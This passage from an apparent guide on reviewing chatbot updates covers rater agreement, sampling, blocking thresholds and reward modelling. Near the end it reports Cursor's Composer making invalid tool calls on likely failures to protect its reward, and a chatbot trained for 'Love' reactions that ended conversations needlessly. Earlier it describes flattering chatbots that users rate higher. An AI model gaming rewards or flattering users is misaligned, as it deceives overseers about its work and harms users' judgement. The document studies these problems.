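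The best-controlled comparison of single and side-by-side review comes from translation, although translations, like paintings, are very different from condolences. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators assess the same machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 with single translations, 0.36 with side-by-side marking and 0.24 with a choice alone. For Chinese to English, it was 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. Seeing two translations together raised agreement mainly when the translators also had to mark the errors.

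Side-by-side marking had a larger effect on consistency. When both translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it the same way in 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw the two together, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Similarly, if the old and new chatbots both omit condolences, a reviewer who reads their replies an hour apart may flag one omission and overlook the other, and the approval review would then show a difference between the versions that does not exist.

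Comparison doesn't make people sensitive to small differences, though. In a follow-up to the experiment on comforting messages, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which one showed better empathic communication. A language model had scored the conversations, and its scores for participants' first conversations ranged from −11 to 12. When two conversations differed by 1 point, people chose the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was 5 points and 93% when it was 10. A one-point gap may have been noise in the model's scoring rather than a difference people missed.

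A comparison also doesn't show whether either reply was acceptable. The new version could win most of the pairs and still hurt one customer in ten. The review needs a count of bad replies, which requires reviewers to judge each reply separately.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, collects both kinds of judgement. According to its report *Command A* (2025), annotators see two replies to the same prompt in random order. They score each from 1 to 5, can label common failures, and then say which reply they prefer and how strongly. The support chatbot's reviewers could do the same with the five questions. In translation, Song and colleagues found that side-by-side marking revealed subtle errors without altering the overall assessment of each system. This is some evidence against the worry that a decent reply might look bad beside an excellent one and distort the count.

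### Hiding the version

Reviewers should not know which reply came from the candidate update. Developers hope that their new version is better, and a reviewer who has heard them talk about it may judge its replies generously. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 801 people read AI-written replies about a personal conflict. Some were told that a human had written the replies, and others that an AI had. The human label raised the quality rating by 0.64 points. A "new version" label might have a smaller or different effect, but a company can avoid it by removing the label and shuffling the order of the replies.

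Reviewers may still recognise the version from its style. Chi and colleagues showed lay raters three unlabelled replies to the same post, one in the model's default style, one written as a friend and one written as a therapist. The raters identified the style correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With the sample update that limits replies to 60 words, reviewers would recognise the new version immediately. The company can't hide the length, but it can ask reviewers at the end which version they thought each reply came from and what they had expected of the update. If those who expected an improvement also rated the new version higher, their verdicts deserve less weight.

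### Experts, lay raters and the people served

Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to find than experts, but they miss the faults that matter most here. In the 2025 study, their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter had written "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everyone's. Of four crowdworkers, one called it validating, one said it encouraged the other person to elaborate, one said it showed understanding, and one called it dismissive. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the same response, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

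Averaging ratings from more crowdworkers did not close the gap, and neither did the hour of training that EPITOME's crowdworkers received. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters reward good intentions. This is reasonable when judging a friend's clumsy reply, but not a chatbot's, because there are no good intentions behind it.

Chi and colleagues found the same weakness in 94 lay raters, about three of whom rated each reply. In 18 of the 30 cases where both experts had marked an endorsement, a majority of the reply's raters noticed it too (60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%). When both experts had found no endorsement, the majority agreed 86% of the time.

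Their study also shows how an update could slip past lay reviewers. The friendly style came from one line in the prompt telling the model it was a close friend of the user. With that line, the model agreed with the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than when the prompt made it a therapist. Yet on a scale from 0 to 4, the lay raters scored the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist's 2.78 and the default 2.73, differences too small to tell from chance. A company that tested the new line by asking ordinary people whether the replies were helpful would have approved it without learning that it changed how often the model agreed with users.

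Reviewers with expertise in communication or counselling therefore seem worth paying for, although even psychiatrists can disagree sharply about such replies.

One objection is that experts are the wrong people to ask, because the customer is the one who needs to feel understood. If a panel calls a reply empathic but the grieving customer who received it found it cold, the panel is mistaken, however closely its members agree.

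Some evidence supports this view. For six of the questions in the Perceived Empathy framework, the people who had shared their troubles also rated the replies. The crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' ratings of their doctor's empathy were associated with their anxiety after the consultation, their emotional well-being and their satisfaction. The doctors' ratings of their own empathy were associated with none of these and hardly correlated with the patients' ratings (0.12). *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which clients' perceptions of empathy predicted therapy success better than therapists' or observers' ratings did.

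These findings are all weaker than they look. People who seek support and crowdworkers both tend to give high marks, which raises kappa even when they like different things about a reply. The cancer study shows that doctors judge themselves poorly, which is little evidence about outside experts. Its patients also rated both empathy and satisfaction, so those who were pleased in general would have given high ratings for both. In therapy, a later meta-analysis, *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018), found a moderate correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome across 6,138 clients. Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately a therapist had judged the client's state of mind. Observers, who are in much the same position as reviewers, therefore do notice something that matters to clients.

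The stronger reply to the objection is that people can like a response that harms them. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot took the user's side and the other did not. People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies higher and were more inclined to use it again. Compared with the other group, they also became about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The participants were not bystanders, because they were judging replies to their own problems. The experiment had no neutral version, so it is unclear whether the flattery made people more stubborn or the criticism made them more conciliatory, but in either case users gave higher ratings to the version that left them less willing to make up.

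Users and experts know different things. Only the mourner knows whether a reply felt cold, but an outsider will more easily notice if it quietly encouraged her to blame her brother for the funeral arrangements. For the support chatbot, the company could recruit some recently bereaved people to help write the questions and rate a portion of the replies, while only the experts' verdicts count towards blocking an update. If the bereaved raters often dislike replies that the experts pass, the questions need revision. Surveying the chatbot's own distressed customers would be more direct, but those who got the worst replies may well have closed the window before any survey appeared.

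### Finding the rare conversations

The company must draw its sample from the rare cases, because even excellent reviewers can't judge how the support chatbot responds to distress if they never see it. Distressed people account for 0.5% of the chatbot's conversations, so a random sample of 200 would include one such conversation on average, and 37% of such samples would include none (0.995 to the power of 200). Reviewers reading at random would have to get through about 40,000 conversations to find 200 with distressed people.

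To find them, it can use a program that flags likely distress, set to flag too much rather than too little. If the program flagged 3,000 conversations a week, including 900 of the 1,000 that involve distress, reviewers would have to open about 670 flagged conversations to find 200 real cases, which is tedious but feasible. The 100 distress cases that the program missed are harder to find. They may be customers who briefly mention a death while asking about a bill, a detail the chatbot is also likely to overlook. Reviewers could also look for them in requests for bereavement refunds and conversations that ended in a complaint.

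The candidate update has not talked to any of these people, so the company feeds it their messages, with names removed, and reviewers read its replies. This works well for a first reply. Later turns are harder because a real customer would have responded differently to the new answer, so the rest of the old conversation no longer fits. Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, and they note that soothing and endorsing could build up over a longer exchange. Reviewers can test some later turns by playing the customer themselves.

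The 200 messages should be drawn at random from those sent by distressed customers. Choosing the messages most likely to cause trouble is a sensible way to test the reviewers. Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies from across the range of endorsement, because raters who see almost no endorsement can't show whether they recognise it. But they warned that a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

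The same applies to a gate. Suppose that a tenth of distressed customers' messages are difficult, and that the chatbot fails on 20% of those and 3% of the rest. If reviewers read 100 of each kind, they will find about 23 bad replies in 200, or 11.5%, which looks far worse than the current version's 4%. Weighted by how common each kind is, the true rate is 4.7% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3%), only slightly worse than the current version. A company that oversamples difficult messages has to apply these weights before it compares the result with any limit.

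### How many bad replies should block an update

If the company draws 200 messages at random, it can calculate in advance how well a blocking rule will perform. The current version gives a bad reply to 4% of distressed customers, so an update that is no worse will give about 8 bad replies in 200. A harmful update, with a rate of 10%, will give about 20. The actual counts will vary by chance, following a binomial distribution. The table shows how often each rule would block the two kinds of update if the reviewers made no mistakes.

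| Block the update if the 200 replies include at least | Harmful updates caught | Good updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad replies | 99.6% | 28.1% |
| 12 bad replies | 98.3% | 10.7% |
| 14 bad replies | 94.3% | 3.1% |
| 16 bad replies | 85.7% | 0.7% |
| 18 bad replies | 71.5% | 0.1% |

Blocking at 14 is a reasonable compromise, although the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A smaller sample makes both errors more common. With 100 replies and a limit of 7, the review would block 88% of harmful updates and 11% of good ones.

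The table also simplifies the problem, because real updates will not all have a bad-reply rate of exactly 4% or 10%. An update at 7% would give a bad reply to 30 more distressed people a week than the current version, and it would pass under the rule of 14 almost half the time.

The assumption of perfect reviewers matters even more. If reviewers noticed 60% of bad replies and wrongly flagged 14% of good ones, as the lay majority did with endorsement, they would flag about 37 of a harmful update's 200 replies and about 32 of a good update's. A limit of 14 would then block almost every update, and no other limit would separate the two kinds well. The company can detect this problem by mixing in unlabelled replies from the current version. If reviewers flag 32 of those as well, the flags reflect how strict the reviewers are rather than how bad the update is.

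Even if reviewers find no bad replies among 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because an update with that rate would produce 200 good replies in a row about 5% of the time. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit.) For the support chatbot, 1.5% would mean 15 people a week. A rarer and more serious fault, such as encouraging self-harm in one distressed conversation in 1,000, would be absent from a sample of 200 replies 82% of the time, and the company would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing even one example. Reviewers should test for such faults by writing messages designed to provoke them, rather than by counting them in a sample, and a single failure should stop the release.

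### Several replies to the same message

Because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, a company may want to collect several replies to each message. It could take four replies to each of 50 messages and still have 200 to review, but it would learn less than from 200 replies to different messages, because an update that mishandles a message once will probably mishandle it again. Thinking Machines' 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman, which had identical openings, are an extreme example of how little repeats can add.

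The loss depends on how strongly the verdicts on replies to the same message are correlated:

effective sample size = number of replies / (1 + (replies per message − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation is 0.3, the 200 replies carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 105, independent replies. If the bad-reply rate also varies from message to message according to a beta distribution, a standard assumption for such data, a review using the rule of 14 would catch about 87% of harmful updates instead of 94% and block about 9% of good ones instead of 3%.

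The company should therefore have its reviewers check 200 different messages with one reply each, and keep repeats for a later step. When a reviewer finds a bad reply, running the same message another 20 times will show whether the update nearly always fails on it or failed once by chance, which developers need to know before they try to fix it. Near-duplicate messages reduce the information in the sample, as repeats do. If a delayed flight strands a funeral party and 40 of its members write to the chatbot on the same afternoon, their messages are not 40 independent tests of how it handles grief.

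## When reviewers disagree

A blocking rule works only if reviewers recognise bad replies. Without an answer key, the usual way to check this is to see whether experts agree. Three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies to people with serious mental health problems agreed very little.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answer 90 invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on sample replies. Each then scored all 360 replies alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. The factors included the severity of possible harm,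 empathy, active listening and "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI and advised professional help.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

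The variance between raters reflects how strict each rater is. The remaining variance has other causes, such as carelessness or one rater's dislike of a particular phrase. A common guideline counts intraclass correlations (ICCs) below 0.40 as poor and those of 0.75 or more as excellent. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, with 0.204 for empathy. The ICC for all factors pooled was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from the raters.

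The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these replies were about 0.60 points from the three-person average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26). The psychiatrists therefore disagreed substantially about every topic, and somewhat more about the topics where mistakes are most dangerous.

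The reviewers disagreed most about boundaries. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this factor, while Rater A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. In an interview afterwards, Rater C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

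Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. Reviewer A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it could not. Reviewer B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed even a safe reply if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Reviewer C looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores overall. Since all three outlooks are respectable in psychiatry, the researchers think the reviewers disagree on principle and that better instructions would not change this.

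Three raters are too few to fully support that conclusion. Each outlook belongs to one person, so nobody can separate C's outlook from C's personal strictness. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. The interviews also took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found good reasons afterward for scores they gave on impulse. Jafari and colleagues ask for replications with other panels.

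The rating scale probably caused some of the trouble too. On boundaries, a 2 meant that a reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where warranted. A reply that recommended a doctor but had no disclaimer fitted half of each description. C apparently scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. The harm scale is also confusing, because it defines 5 as no foreseeable harm while the paper's text treats high scores as more harm. If the raters followed the scale, C's average harm score of about 4.75 means that C found the replies less harmful than the other two did, the opposite of the paper's conclusion about C.

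### What averaging removes

Random errors partly cancel when a company averages several raters' scores. The reliability of the average depends on the ICC of a single rater and the number of raters, k:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For the three psychiatrists, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. Reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists. The table shows Jafari and colleagues' results for one rater and for the average of three, and its last column applies the formula to each factor.

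| Factor | ICC of one rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| All factors | 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 |

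Averaging works better when single raters are moderately reliable. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how chatbots behaved from day to day as a user's delusions grew. On the vaguest of their questions, about interpretation, the ICC was 0.512 for a single rater and 0.807 for the average of all four.

But the formula treats every disagreement as error that a larger panel would reduce, and adding reviewers doesn't reduce a difference of principle. On boundaries, A's scores averaged 3.82 and C's 2.13. A panel of six psychiatrists like A and three like C would average 3.26, and one with the numbers reversed would average 2.69. Both averages would be steady from week to week, though neither would match the view of anyone on the panel. The difference between them would depend entirely on whom the company had recruited.

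A constant difference in strictness matters less when the same reviewers judge both the old and new versions. If reviewer C gives nearly everything a 2, C's scores for the two versions will be almost equal, so they will add little to the comparison but won't bias it.

Some disagreements about single replies also cancel out over a whole set. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual comparisons but ranked the six models identically. This is only mildly reassuring for an approval gate, because a candidate update is usually nearly tied with the version it replaces, and disagreement can more easily change the order of models that are nearly tied. The same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with a probability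 of 0.86, because a longer list has more near-ties.

### Why other experts agreed more

The communication experts in Kumar and colleagues' 2025 study reached a median weighted kappa of 0.58, more than twice the psychiatrists' pooled ICC. The choice of statistic explains little of this gap. The experts' version of kappa and the psychiatrists' ICC usually give similar values, because both penalise large differences heavily and count it as disagreement when one reviewer is stricter than another.

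The communication experts agreed with each other more than the psychiatrists did, but the gap is smaller on similar questions. Many of the experts' questions were about easily visible behaviour such as giving advice, but three were close to the psychiatrists' empathy factor. The experts' kappa was 0.53 on whether the responder understood the other person's feelings, 0.53 on whether the response expressed warmth or compassion, and 0.39 on how far it validated emotions. Even the lowest of these is about twice the psychiatrists' 0.204.

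The replies themselves may explain much of the rest, because the ICC falls when replies hardly differ in quality. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* reports an extreme case. Its raters agreed most about four chatbots that never got beyond the first stage of recognising the delusion, but Krippendorff's alpha for these was below zero because there was almost no real variation. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in three of their four collections by choosing ten conversations from the quarter that crowdworkers had scored highest, ten from the lowest quarter and thirty from the middle. People had written all the responses, and some were plainly dismissive. The psychiatrists read replies from four capable chatbots, which may have differed less in quality.

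A rough calculation shows that a narrower spread in quality between replies could lower the ICC substantially, even if the raters' errors stayed the same. At an ICC of 0.5, the variance between replies equals all the other variance combined. Halving the spread cuts that variance to a quarter, so the ICC becomes 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20, which is almost exactly the psychiatrists' figure for empathy. But spread can't be the whole explanation, because A's average empathy score was 1.24 points higher than C's for the same replies.

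The panels also differed in background. Kumar and colleagues' three experts came from the same field and one had trained with another, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical orientations. Longer calibration can't explain why the communication experts agreed more closely, since they had only brief instructions and the psychiatrists had a 90-minute session. Clinicians can also agree, as the two clinically trained raters in Chi and colleagues' study did closely on how soothing a reply was. The students who coded therapy sessions for *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* agreed well after training on a written scheme. They were not clinicians, and may have found it easier to adopt the scheme's standard because they had no long-held standard of their own.

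The psychiatrists also had the harder task. They had to judge how a reply might affect a severely ill person they knew only from one message. B remarked that two raters may each imagine a different person receiving the reply. Most of Kumar and colleagues' questions were about what the supporter had done, which takes less imagination to judge.

The support chatbot's condolences are closer to Kumar and colleagues' conversations than to a psychiatric emergency, and its reviewers answer narrow questions, which should help them agree. However, about nine in ten replies will be acceptable even after a harmful update, so quality will vary little, as was probably the case for the psychiatrists. The company should therefore expect low agreement figures and check them on a practice set with more bad replies before concluding that its reviewers are unreliable.

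### How a split panel looks to a reward model

Disagreement can do further damage if the company also uses reviewers' verdicts to train the chatbot. Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a single number, its reward, and assumes that

probability of preferring reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

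If 75% of people prefer A, the model fits a gap of about 1.1 between the two rewards. The gap is about 2.2 if 90% prefer A, and zero if 50% do.

Suppose that reply A reminds a grieving customer that she is talking to a machine, and reply B doesn't. Half of one panel considers the reminder essential and the other half finds it cruel. Another panel doesn't care, and its members choose roughly at random. Both panels split 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two replies equal rewards. The company can safely let the chatbot give either reply if the panel is indifferent. But if the panel is divided, either choice will seem like a mistake to half of the experts, and the company couldn't tell from the rewards that it had a decision to make.

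The model loses this information because it treats disagreement as random noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the model by assuming that each annotator's bias is random and follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values. It says the model is useful because it leads to a simple training procedure, not because it captures all of these factors.

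Most disagreement doesn't look like noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another public collection of human judgements. More than three quarters of the disagreements the researchers sampled involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so the exact shares are uncertain.

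Many developers reduce several votes to the majority's choice before training, which treats a 2–1 split as unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way strongly favoured one reply even when people were divided. On a scale from 1 to 5, one model's predicted scores for two replies were 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart where annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. Training Bradley–Terry models on each vote separately did not solve the problem, perhaps because a reward model carries over what it has learned from other pairs.

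The effect of plain errors in the labels is less clear. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even a little random noise made reward models much worse. But in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), disagreement between judges changed few of the training pairs. Four language models agreed only modestly on whether answers to legal questions were faithful to their sources (Fleiss' kappa 0.379), yet rebuilding the pairs from the additional judges' verdicts reversed only 1.2% of them. Automated judges on legal questions are a poor stand-in for experts on grief, but the result shows why the company should count how many preferences flip, since two reviewers can score both replies differently and still agree on which is better.

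An easy improvement is to let reviewers call two replies equally good. An indifferent panel would mostly report ties, while a divided one would still report opposite preferences. According to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), forcing people to choose between replies they consider equal also distorts the preference strengths that the reward model learns.

Developers can go further and train a reward model that keeps the spread of opinion. A simple approach is to use the share of people who preferred each reply instead of the majority's choice. But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can only represent a divided vote as a smaller gap between the rewards. They instead give each reply both an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling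 every average and spread would predict the same choices. Fang and colleagues therefore add two judgements about each reply by itself, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

Two replies can have the same average value but very different spreads. Suppose values follow a normal distribution, acceptable means at least 0, and good means at least 1. If 84% of reviewers call the first reply acceptable and 16% call it good, its average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. If 60% call the second acceptable and 40% call it good, its average is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 2. Most reviewers find the first reply mediocre, but they are split on the second. Fang and colleagues report that their method improved both reward models and the chatbots trained with them. The extra labels in their experiments came from other reward models and automated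 judges, so the method still needs to be tested with human experts.

Even so, such models can identify only some divisive replies. The Bradley–Terry models that Zhang and colleagues tested were slightly worse than guessing at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones (0.458 on MultiPref, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model with averages and spreads scored 0.615 and predicted which reply people preferred as well as the Bradley–Terry models did. It might help a company choose which cases to show to more reviewers, but it would miss many divisive ones.

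A single average and spread describe opinion as one broad peak, but two opposed camps form two peaks. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) can represent several peaks. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a small set of separate reward models. If 70% of people prefer reply A, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the required accuracy, not on the number of annotators.

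Those reward models may not correspond to real groups of reviewers, because pairwise choices can't show who thinks alike. For example, two panels might each rank three replies, one warm, one neutral and one brisk. In the first panel, half the members rank them warm, neutral, brisk, and the other half reverse that order. In the second, half rank them neutral, warm, brisk, and the other half reverse that order. Every pair splits 50–50 in both panels, yet the obvious compromise is the neutral reply in the first and the warm one in the second. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying such differences takes rankings of at least three replies. A company that wants to know what divides its experts should therefore sometimes ask them to rank three.

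### What reviewers' errors do to the gate

Reviewers' errors weaken the approval gate even if nobody trains a model on their verdicts. Suppose two independent reviewers each flag 70% of bad replies and wrongly flag 10% of good ones. Their kappa on a harmful update's replies would be 0.24. Kappa and the ICC are nearly the same for yes-or-no verdicts, so these reviewers would agree about as much as the psychiatrists did on empathy.

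In a sample of 200 replies, the reviewer flags about 32 from a harmful update: 14 of the 20 bad replies and 18 of the good ones. The reviewer flags about 25 from an update no worse than the current version. Most of the flags are false in both cases, and chance can easily hide a difference of seven. To keep false blocks at about 5%, the company has to raise its limit from 14 flags to 33. The review then catches only 45% of harmful updates, instead of the 94% it would catch with perfect reviewers.

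A majority vote among three independent reviewers does much better, flagging 78% of bad replies and only 2.8% of good ones. With a limit of 18, the review catches 77% of harmful updates. The table compares ways of combining verdicts on 200 replies.

| Who decides that a reply is bad | Limit | Harmful updates caught | Good updates blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 14 | 94% | 3% |
| One reviewer with the error rates above | 33 | 45% | 5% |
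| Majority of three, with independent errors | 18 | 77% | 5% |
| Majority of three who all give the same verdict on half of the replies | 26 | 56% | 4% |
| Majority of three, one of whom flags every reply | 54 | 42% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 71 | 37% | 5% |

The benefit of a panel depends on its members making different mistakes. If all three reviewers are led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on half of the replies by a shared cue such as a polished tone, the catch rate falls to 56%. Reviewers who trained together or discuss replies as they go are likely to make the same mistakes.

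One member with a different standard can do even more damage. If one of the three reviewers flags every reply on principle, much as Rater C did over disclaimers, a reply counts as bad whenever either of the others flags it. The panel then catches 42% of harmful updates, slightly fewer than a single reviewer would, at three times the cost. The company would notice the problem immediately from each reviewer's flag rate, but not from the majority's verdicts alone.

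Three reviewers reading the same 200 replies do 600 readings. If random error were the only problem, the company could use those readings slightly better by giving each reviewer 200 different replies. With 600 replies read once each and a limit of 89, the review would catch 80% of harmful updates and block about 4% of good ones. However, the company would not learn whether the reviewers agree. A sensible compromise is to give most replies to one reviewer each and perhaps 50 to all three, which is enough to reveal a reviewer with a different standard.

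### Ways to settle a disagreement

The right response depends on what the reviewers disagree about. If they have understood the same words differently, clearer questions help. For example, the company could split the boundaries scale into two questions, whether the reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it should have said so. A and C would almost certainly have agreed on the first and still disagreed on the second, but the company would know exactly what they disagreed about.

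In adjudication, reviewers discuss the replies they disagree on and settle on one verdict. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, because someone would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and long discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. This objection is strong if the purpose is to find out what psychiatrists think, but a company running a gate wants reviewers to apply one standard consistently, so conforming to that standard is part of the job. Kumar and colleagues cite research on a related framework in which trained raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73. Reviewers should discuss practice replies before the review, so that a senior colleague's opinion doesn't influence the verdicts that count.

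Another option is to count a reply as bad if any expert objects to it. For single replies, this rule performs worst of the methods in the table. Three reviewers together catch nearly every bad reply, but they also wrongly flag 27% of the good ones, and these false alarms hide the real difference between the versions. The rule works better for rare and dangerous faults. If one expert thinks a reply encourages self-harm, the release should wait while a second expert looks at the reply, no matter how many others passed it.

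When experts disagree about what the chatbot ought to do, somebody has to choose. Averaging their views is still a choice, as Jafari and colleagues point out. It produces a compromise that nobody selected and that affects people differently. Strict disclaimers may drive away people who have no other help, while lax ones may leave somebody in a crisis without directions to a professional. It is better for a named person to write down the policy, the reasons for it and the view that was rejected. Reviewers can then judge whether replies follow the policy, which is a narrower question than whether they like it. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that experts declare their outlook before rating, so the company can see whether an update pleases experts from one school of thought and alarms those from another.

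People other than psychiatrists should also help shape such a policy. Huang, Cecil and colleagues, in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, surveyed 191 American caregivers about GPT-4o's answers to questions on children's infections. Medical disclaimers increased trust when the risk was high and reduced confidence when it was low. If bereaved customers reacted the same way, neither A's standard nor C's would suit every conversation. The policy could require the support chatbot to remind customers that it is an AI when they mention self-harm or ask for medical advice, but not when they request a refund for a cancelled flight to a funeral.

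The company could also give different users different behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use a set of reward models, each of which produces its own version of the chatbot. The system can combine the versions' answers into one, let users pick a version, or choose one at random, with probability proportional to its support. Random choice preserves variety in story writing, but it could give a grieving user the cold version, which would be hard to defend.

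Letting users choose makes more sense where tastes differ. Huang and colleagues found that warmer answers generally went with higher satisfaction, but while some caregivers valued the emotional support, others found it insincere from a machine. But a person whose father has just died is unlikely to look for a tone setting, so the chatbot would often have to guess the preferred tone from a few lines of text. Users may also prefer a version that harms them, as people who discussed their quarrels with a flattering chatbot did. The company could therefore offer a choice of tone and length while keeping the rules on crises and flattery the same for everybody. Each version would need its own review, since an update might harm one and leave the others unchanged. With three versions, reviewers would have to read 600 replies instead of 200.

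## When approval comes late

Training can continue while reviewers read 200 replies, so the model may be several versions ahead of the one they judged by the time they reach a verdict. Three delays contribute to this. The feedback delay is the time between a reply and somebody's judgement of it. The training lag is the time between that judgement and the training step that uses it. The decision delay is the time between a candidate update being ready and somebody approving or rejecting it. Better software can shorten the training lag, but the decision delay depends mainly on how many reviewers a company has and how many updates it sends them.

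### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor keeps all three delays short, partly by leaving people out of the release decision. Each five-hour cycle of its real-time training starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. At the end of the cycle, Cursor releases the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the retrained weights) if automated tests, including its own CursorBench, show no significant regression. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit.

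The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that users are reacting to the same version that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues want this for two reasons. User reactions are noisy even when fresh, so training needs large batches to make progress, and older data would make progress harder still. Older data also makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

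In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Part of the training reward came from Composer's edits, so the rise in edits kept may show little more than the direct effect of that reward.

Besides asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, Composer also raised its reward without doing better work by making invalid tool calls. Tool calls are the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out any example that contained an invalid call, so such a call could never lower the reward. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted them as failures.

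Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes such tricks, because users who want working code react badly when they don't get it. This depends on users noticing the fault and reacting in a way that software can record. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn more "Love" reactions from users on its messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the versions trained harder for these reactions received more of them. The version trained hardest also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers found this by reading replies, because the reaction count had only risen.

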